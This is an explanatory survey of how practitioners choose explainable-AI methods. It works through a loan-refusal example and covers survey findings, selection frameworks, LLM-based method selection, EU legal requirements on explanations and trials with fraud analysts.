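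Software determines some of practitioners' choices. In the survey, 26.5% of respondents found it unclear how to set a method's parameters. Keeping the defaults also affects the kind of explanation users get. With LIME, for example, they get scores for age groups instead of ages. Software also limits which methods people try. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees described unmaintained libraries and said that existing tools covered only a fixed set of classification tasks.

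Sometimes people know which method they want but lack access to the model. In the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from other companies. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material (having the greatest impact). For such systems, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A lender that buys its scoring model may therefore have to choose between query-only methods and whatever explanation the supplier provides. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum led by the Bank and the FCA, also list limited supplier transparency as a recurring problem with generative AI.

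A lack of computing power or data can also rule out methods. One or the other was a problem for 29.4% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, and some of the NLP experts found their usual methods infeasible for large language models.

The most serious cause is probably that practitioners have no way to test whether a method has worked. In the survey, 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Without a test, an unsuitable method never visibly fails, so its users have no reason to replace it. Researchers have had the same problem. Chaszczewicz notes that the paper that introduced SmoothGrad judged its maps by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with.

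For a simple test, the lender could show some applicants their explanations and ask what they would have to change to get the loan. If many said "earn more", the lender would know that a list of scores was the wrong choice, however faithful the scores were.

Some organisations may give explanations little priority. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, took part in the research. The question also made respondents choose between performance and explanation, a choice banks don't always face.

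### When a familiar method is good enough

Ease of use can be a sound reason to choose a method. Good documentation helps users implement a method correctly, and an actively maintained library is more likely to have had its bugs fixed. An analyst who has read hundreds of SHAP charts may also notice an odd one that a beginner would miss. A theoretically better method can easily lose its advantage if the user sets it up incorrectly.

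A familiar method is often enough for finding a suspected error. Suppose an engineer thinks a bug is making the lender's software ignore the guarantor box. If so, the refused applicant's score would be 4 instead of 6, and three methods would give these results for the guarantor:

| Method | Working software | Software with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the guarantor | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
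| Gradient | 2 | 0 |

The methods give different explanations of the working software but all reveal the bug, so choosing the one the engineer knows best does little harm. The engineer can then confirm the bug by submitting the same application with and without a guarantor. The explanation only has to suggest where to look, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

This defence is weaker when the engineer has no particular error in mind. An explanation that looks normal doesn't show that the model is sound, because a model can use a sensitive feature without either LIME or SHAP revealing it. The engineer also needs a suitable case. For an applicant with no savings, all three methods would give the guarantor zero even if the software worked.

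Low stakes are another good reason to use a default. Firms in the 2024 UK survey rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality and 16% as high. Comparing a dozen explanation methods for a model that sorts internal emails would be wasteful. However, these ratings mainly reflect the impact on the firm. Wrongly refusing one loan barely affects a bank's finances but may matter a great deal to the applicant.

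*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) offers some support for SHAP as a default on tabular data. Its scoring procedure favoured SHAP for the main system in two applications, detecting fraud and predicting which employees will leave. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the procedure used the same built-in ratings of each method both times. In both applications, it also recommended counterfactuals for people who want to reverse an adverse decision, as the refused applicant does.

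## Procedures for matching a method to an application

Some procedures for choosing an explanation method start from the question a person asks, and others from the person's role, a list of requirements or a set of measurements. Most determine some of the four parts of the classification and leave the rest to the user's judgement.

### Starting from the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They grouped existing methods by what the reader receives, such as rules or feature importance, and worked out which questions each group could answer. They then used this list of questions in interviews with 20 designers at IBM and added new user questions that came up.

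Their question bank has nine categories. A developer can cover three of them, the training data, the output and the model's performance, with documentation and test results. The other six require an explanation method. The table applies them to the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 2, savings of 1 and a guarantor.

| Category | Applicant's question | Suitable explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
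| How | How does the lender decide? | Tree or rules for the whole model | A short flow chart |
| Why | Why did I score 6? | Feature scores | Income 3, savings 2, guarantor 1 |
| Why not | Why didn't I get the loan? | Counterfactual | Savings were 1/3 too low |
| What if | What if my income rose to 2.5? | Effect curve | The score would still be 6 |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Counterfactual | Savings of 4/3 |
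| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Rule | Anything, if savings stay below 4/3 |

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a design process around the question bank. A team collects its users' questions, uses a guide to match them to available techniques, and checks the finished explanation against those questions. This gives designers and engineers a common vocabulary, which they often lack.

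The question a user asks usually determines the target and the family, but not the extraction mechanism. For example, "Why did I score 6?" calls for feature scores, which both gradients and Shapley values provide, but gradients rank this applicant's income last while Shapley values rank it first. The team still has to choose between the two methods, and choose a baseline if the method needs one.

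### Decision trees and roles

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, provide a decision tree for AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), IBM's open-source toolkit. For a model, the user makes these choices:

1. a fixed explanation, or an interactive one
2. an explanation of the data, or of the model
3. one prediction, or the whole model
4. a model that is readable or explains itself, or a post-hoc method
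5. for one prediction, features or similar cases; for the whole model, a surrogate or a visualisation

Arya and colleagues follow the tree for three people at a bank. All three want a fixed, post-hoc explanation of the model.

| Person | Aim | Remaining choices | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Check that an approval was justified | One prediction, similar cases | ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants |
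| Refused applicant | Find out what to change | One prediction, features | Contrastive Explanations Method, which finds what was enough for the decision and what had to be absent |
| Executive | Check that the model is generally reasonable | Whole model, surrogate | ProfWeight, which uses the complex model to improve a simpler one |

The applicant's branch is too broad. Arya and colleagues put LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together under "features", so an applicant who wants to know what to change could get a list of scores from LIME or SHAP instead. The 2019 toolkit avoided this only because it contained neither method. Splitting the branch by family would fix this.

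*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) starts with four roles. Developers build the model, operators use its outputs to make decisions, validators audit it, and subjects are affected by the results. The paper recommends counterfactuals for operators, validators and subjects, and sparse autoencoders only for developers.

A person's role is a good guide to how technical an explanation can be, but people in the same role can need different explanations. For example, loan applicants are all subjects, but one who wants a loan needs a counterfactual, while one who suspects a clerical error needs to see the figures the lender recorded.

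### Cards for methods and needs

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) describes methods and needs on separate cards. A method card covers the data and models the method works with, the explanation it produces, the available software, and properties such as stability and computing time. A needs card covers the application, the person's background, the information they want, and constraints such as privacy.

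A questionnaire helps an analyst fill in the needs card. It includes whether an approximate explanation is acceptable, how much time the person has to read it, and whether the explanation may show other people's records. For the refused applicant, the two cards might connect like this:

| Applicant's need | Relevant properties of the method |
|---|---|
| A change that leads to approval | Family, fidelity to the model |
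| A change the applicant can make | Plausibility, ability to hold features fixed |
| A short answer | Number of features in the explanation |
| The same answer if the lender reruns the method | Stability |

Vermeire and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general mapping between the two cards. One property can serve several needs, and one need can depend on several properties. They therefore leave the matching to an expert, who should analyse each application separately and record the reasons for the choice and its remaining risks.

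This is honest, but it leaves the hardest step to the expert. The cards may help mainly by providing a written record, which makes a poor choice easier to spot and correct.

### Guidance for one field

A guide can be more specific if it covers only one field. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed over 100 studies of AI systems that analyse images of tissue. They match five questions to methods and to ways of checking the results:

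| Question | Methods | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM or attention maps; LIME or RISE without access to the internals | Compare with regions that experts marked |
| How much did each feature contribute? | LRP, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT; SHAP for readable features such as cell counts | Insertion and deletion tests, or ROAR |
| Does this region affect the prediction? | Occlusion or RISE | Insertion and deletion tests, or ROAR |
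| Why did the model decide this way? | TCAV, prototypes, counterfactuals and others | Compare concepts with experts' labels, at several hospitals |
| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals for borderline cases, prototypes for ambiguous ones | Set similarity thresholds separately for each hospital and scanner |

When analysts hide part of a slide to extract an explanation, Innani and colleagues advise blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because nothing in a real slide looks like a black square.

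One recommendation is to report at least one gradient-based method and one method that alters the input, and to treat agreement between them as stronger evidence. But methods can agree and still mislead, so hiding the region they highlight and measuring the change in the model's output is a more direct check.

An explanation may sometimes be unnecessary. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only advisable. Innani and colleagues themselves take a middle position, with stronger requirements for riskier uses.

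### Selecting by measurement

Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, choose a method for a skin-lesion classifier intended for a chip with 512 kB of working memory. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the classifier and the users' priorities, then shortlists up to five methods.
2. Fixed rules remove methods that the chip can't run. After the system and the classifier have taken their share, 184 kB of memory remains for explanations.
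3. The researchers measure each remaining configuration's fidelity with insertion and deletion tests, its stability when the image changes slightly, and its estimated cost in time and memory.
4. They keep the Pareto-optimal configurations. A configuration is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on one.
5. The language model makes the final choice from this set, under fixed rules.

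They tested 67 configurations, nearly all of them variants of class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. These four were all Pareto-optimal for at least one set of priorities:

| Configuration | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| CAM reduced to two levels, with a threshold of 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CAM with only the top 4% of cells | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| CAM reduced to a single cell | 0.05 | 1.00 |

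Pareto selection removes options that are worse on every measure, but someone still has to decide how much each measure matters. For example, a map with a single cell is useless, but its stability is perfect because it has nothing to vary. Pareto selection keeps it because no configuration can beat it on that measure.

Plain CAM was among the final choices whether the priority was clinical quality, low computation or a balance of the two. It was almost certain to need the least computation, because the variants start from a CAM map and process it further. The final rules also required the language model to include the configuration with the highest fidelity, with ties going to the one that needed the least computation, so the model had no real choice about including CAM.

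No doctor reviewed the maps, and the researchers did not time the methods on the chip itself. The classifier was right about only 67% of the test images, so improving it was probably more urgent than explaining it.

### Language models that choose a method

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez et al., 2025) automatically chooses an explanation method for each case. It runs SHAP, LIME and anchors, selects one by its scores on several metrics, and has a language model write up the result for an engineer, a specialist or a layperson. On two medical datasets, LIME had lower infidelity than SHAP (0.30 against 0.36, and 0.08 against 0.23), and anchors depended on the fewest features.

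The system's weakness is that it selects methods by metrics rather than by what the person wants to know. None of its three methods searches for counterfactuals, so an applicant who asked how to get approved would receive scores or a rule instead. Satisfaction ratings averaged 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, but they came from a language model simulating users.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, propose a system that chooses an explanation tool based on the user's question. In their medical imaging example, a language model identifies the type of question the user has typed and passes the question to one of four explanation tools. Users who already know which tool they want can select it themselves.

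### Is there a selection problem?

Vlases and Morrison support their design with an argument:

1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some techniques can resolve a given uncertainty.
2. People express uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional interfaces need a choice of technique. Somebody therefore has to translate.
3. Designers can't assume that users are able to translate reliably.
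4. Users may therefore choose a technique that doesn't resolve their uncertainty.

They call this the selection problem. In symbols, it occurs when

ê ∉ E*(ω), where ω = (x, y, φ)

Here ê is the chosen technique and E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would help. The user's state of knowledge, ω, consists of the input x, the output y and the gap in understanding φ.

The lending example supports step 1, since the applicant can't learn from feature scores how much to save. Step 3 has much weaker support. Vlases and Morrison cite the existence of the question bank, a study in which some of its questions were hard to tell apart, and research on how explanations fail.

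None of this measures how often users choose the wrong technique. Liao and colleagues made the question bank for designers, and an explanation can fail even when its type is right. In an experiment described earlier, people drew unsupported conclusions from accurate explanations that the researchers had chosen for them. There is better evidence that practitioners find the choice hard. About a quarter of those in one survey had not known which method to use, but the argument is about end users, not practitioners. Vlases and Morrison leave the question of whether users' own choices are unreliable to future studies.

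Such a study could give people a task, like finding out how to get a loan, and let them choose an explanation. Half would choose from technical names like "SHAP" and "counterfactual", and half from plain questions like "What would get me approved?" If the second group chose well, which seems likely when there are only a few options, lenders would need better labels rather than a language model.

The formula also shows a limit of routing by language model. The right technique depends on φ, but the router receives only the user's words. Suppose two applicants both ask, "Why was I refused?" One wants to qualify next time, and the other suspects that the lender recorded their savings incorrectly. The router would choose the same technique for both, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

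Vlases and Morrison recognise that a question may not fully express what a user wants to know, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal. That step seems essential for a question as ambiguous as this one.

### Legal constraints

European Union law also affects the choice of method. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person access to meaningful information about the logic involved.

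The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its introductory text, and lawyers have long disputed whether the right exists. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

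According to the court, a complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling fits counterfactuals and effect curves well. But a letter that says only "You would have got the loan with savings of 1.34" does not reveal that the lender also used the applicant's income and guarantor. A safer letter would list all three features, say how each affected the score, and then give the counterfactual.

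Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness, even if the decision is not fully automated. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. A lender should therefore check the current text of the Act to see whether the right already applies.

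Legal experts have not found existing methods very satisfactory. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed GDPR experts several explanations of a refused loan. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. The table summarises the questionnaire ratings.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Helps the customer understand? | Helps the customer contest the decision? |
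|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP for one decision | 8 | Divided | Evenly divided |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority |
| A rule and a contrasting rule (LORE) | 4 | Evenly divided | No or unsure |

The experts generally judged SHAP and the counterfactuals inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and were divided about LORE. One expert thought a counterfactual would please a customer but do little to reveal discrimination. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study had so few experts that its ranking of the methods is uncertain, but it suggests that a lender shouldn't use the same explanation for a customer and an auditor.

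### Three choices for one lender

Three people want an explanation from the lender. The refused applicant wants a loan, a developer is looking for a programming error, and an auditor is checking for discrimination.

| | Applicant | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The refusal, as opposed to an approval | The score in a case with a known correct answer | The difference in approval rates between two groups |
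| Drivers | Features the applicant can change | Terms of the formula | Input features |
| Family | Counterfactual | Scores | Scores |
| Extraction mechanism | Search over permitted changes | Replacing one term at a time | Giving one group the other's values, one feature at a time |
| Method | Constrained counterfactual search | Intervention on components | Decomposition of the gap |
| Test of success | Applicants who make the change get the loan | The repair also corrects other cases | The auditor correctly predicts the effect of a new rule |

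**The applicant.** As calculated earlier, savings of 1.34 would be enough. The lender should also say how long this will remain true. If it raised the threshold to 8 while the applicant was saving, the applicant could reach 1.34 and still be rejected, even though the explanation was accurate when given.

Suppose a developer typed the last term of the formula as 2·I·G instead of 2·S·G. The software would give the applicant 8 points instead of 6 and approve the loan.

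| Explanation | Correct software | Software with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for income, savings and guarantor | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Values of the three terms | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 4 |

The Shapley values show that something is wrong, but all three have changed, whereas only one term has. Correcting that term from 4 to 2 brings the score back to 6.

The developer should then test the repair on another case. An applicant with an income of 1, savings of 2 and a guarantor should score 9, but the faulty software gives 7. The lender would approve this applicant with either score, so checking only the decision would miss the error.

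A neural network has no terms with known correct values, so the developer would have to search more widely. If the developer suspected that mislabelled loans in the training data were the cause, the drivers should be training examples, and the developer would test the suspicion by retraining the model without those records.

**The auditor.** Suppose all applicants have an income of at least 1 and savings are spread evenly between 0 and 4 in every group. 80% of older applicants have a guarantor, compared with 40% of those under 25. Applicants with a guarantor need savings of 4/3, so two-thirds of them get a loan. Those without one need savings of 4, so almost none get a loan.

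The approval rate is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 = 53% for older applicants and 0.4 × 2/3 = 27% for younger ones. If younger applicants had guarantors as often as older ones, their rate would also be 53%, so the difference in guarantors accounts for the whole gap. Explanations of individual refusals would not reveal the gap, because the formula doesn't use age, so the auditor also needs the applicants' ages.

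To test this result, the auditor can predict that both groups would have an approval rate of 67% if the lender gave everyone 3 points per unit of savings, with or without a guarantor. The auditor can check this prediction by rescoring real applications, and should choose which ones to use. Whether the original gap is unlawful is a separate question that depends partly on whether having a guarantor predicts repayment.

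### Using an interpretable model instead

The lender could also use a model that people can read, and then it would not need most post-hoc methods. The AIX360 tree has a branch for this, and Vermeire and colleagues' questionnaire includes a question about whether a transparent model is an option.

The sensible way to decide is to train a small, readable model alongside the complex one and compare them on loans that neither has seen. The comparison should include accuracy, the money lost on bad loans and the number of good borrowers refused. If the results are similar, the readable model is the better choice because the developer can inspect its terms, the auditor can see how much a guarantor matters, and neither has to worry about an unfaithful explanation.

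The applicant benefits less, because they would still have to work out from the lender's formula that they need savings of 4/3. The EU court has said that a complex formula alone isn't enough, and State and colleagues note that readable models may still need explaining to laypeople. The lender would therefore need to provide a counterfactual, although it could calculate one exactly.

A lender may be unwilling to replace its model. Arya and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to keep its existing mix of models and business rules, and they suggest training readable rules on the complex model's predictions. These surrogate rules remove the problem of faithfulness only if the lender uses them to make its decisions.

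### Trials on real tasks

An early trial with professionals produced little evidence that explanations improve decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to review real payments about which a fraud-detection model was uncertain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The study tested three explanation methods, including TreeInterpreter, which computes feature scores for tree-based models.

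| Information | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | False alarms | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%. The analysts' accuracy fell to about that level when they saw the model's score alone. It was higher when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor the explanations.

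The explanations did save time compared with the data alone. With SHAP, analysts were 23% faster but 2.3 percentage points less accurate. A company with a long queue of payments might accept this trade-off, depending on what a missed fraud costs.

The trial was too small to show which method gave the most accurate decisions. SHAP was 1.1 points ahead of LIME, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±8 points, even ignoring that there were only three analysts. The clearest differences were in speed and opinion, with analysts working fastest with TreeInterpreter and rating LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, as one feature appeared in 90% of them.

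The order of the stages is another weakness. All the analysts saw the data alone first and the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a follow-up with the same three methods and three professional analysts, in a setting closer to their normal work. It found no evidence that the analysts did better with the explanations than with only the data and the model's score.

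Both trials compared methods that produce feature scores, so they tested different extraction mechanisms within one family. The loan experiments described earlier compared families, but found at most weak signs that counterfactuals helped. None of these trials tested a selection procedure. Researchers could test one by randomly assigning some teams to use it and others to choose as they normally would, then comparing how well the teams' users perform.

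A lender could test its choice of explanation with a simpler trial. It could send half of its refused applicants the usual letter and the other half a counterfactual, then count how many in each group later get a loan. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the lender would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
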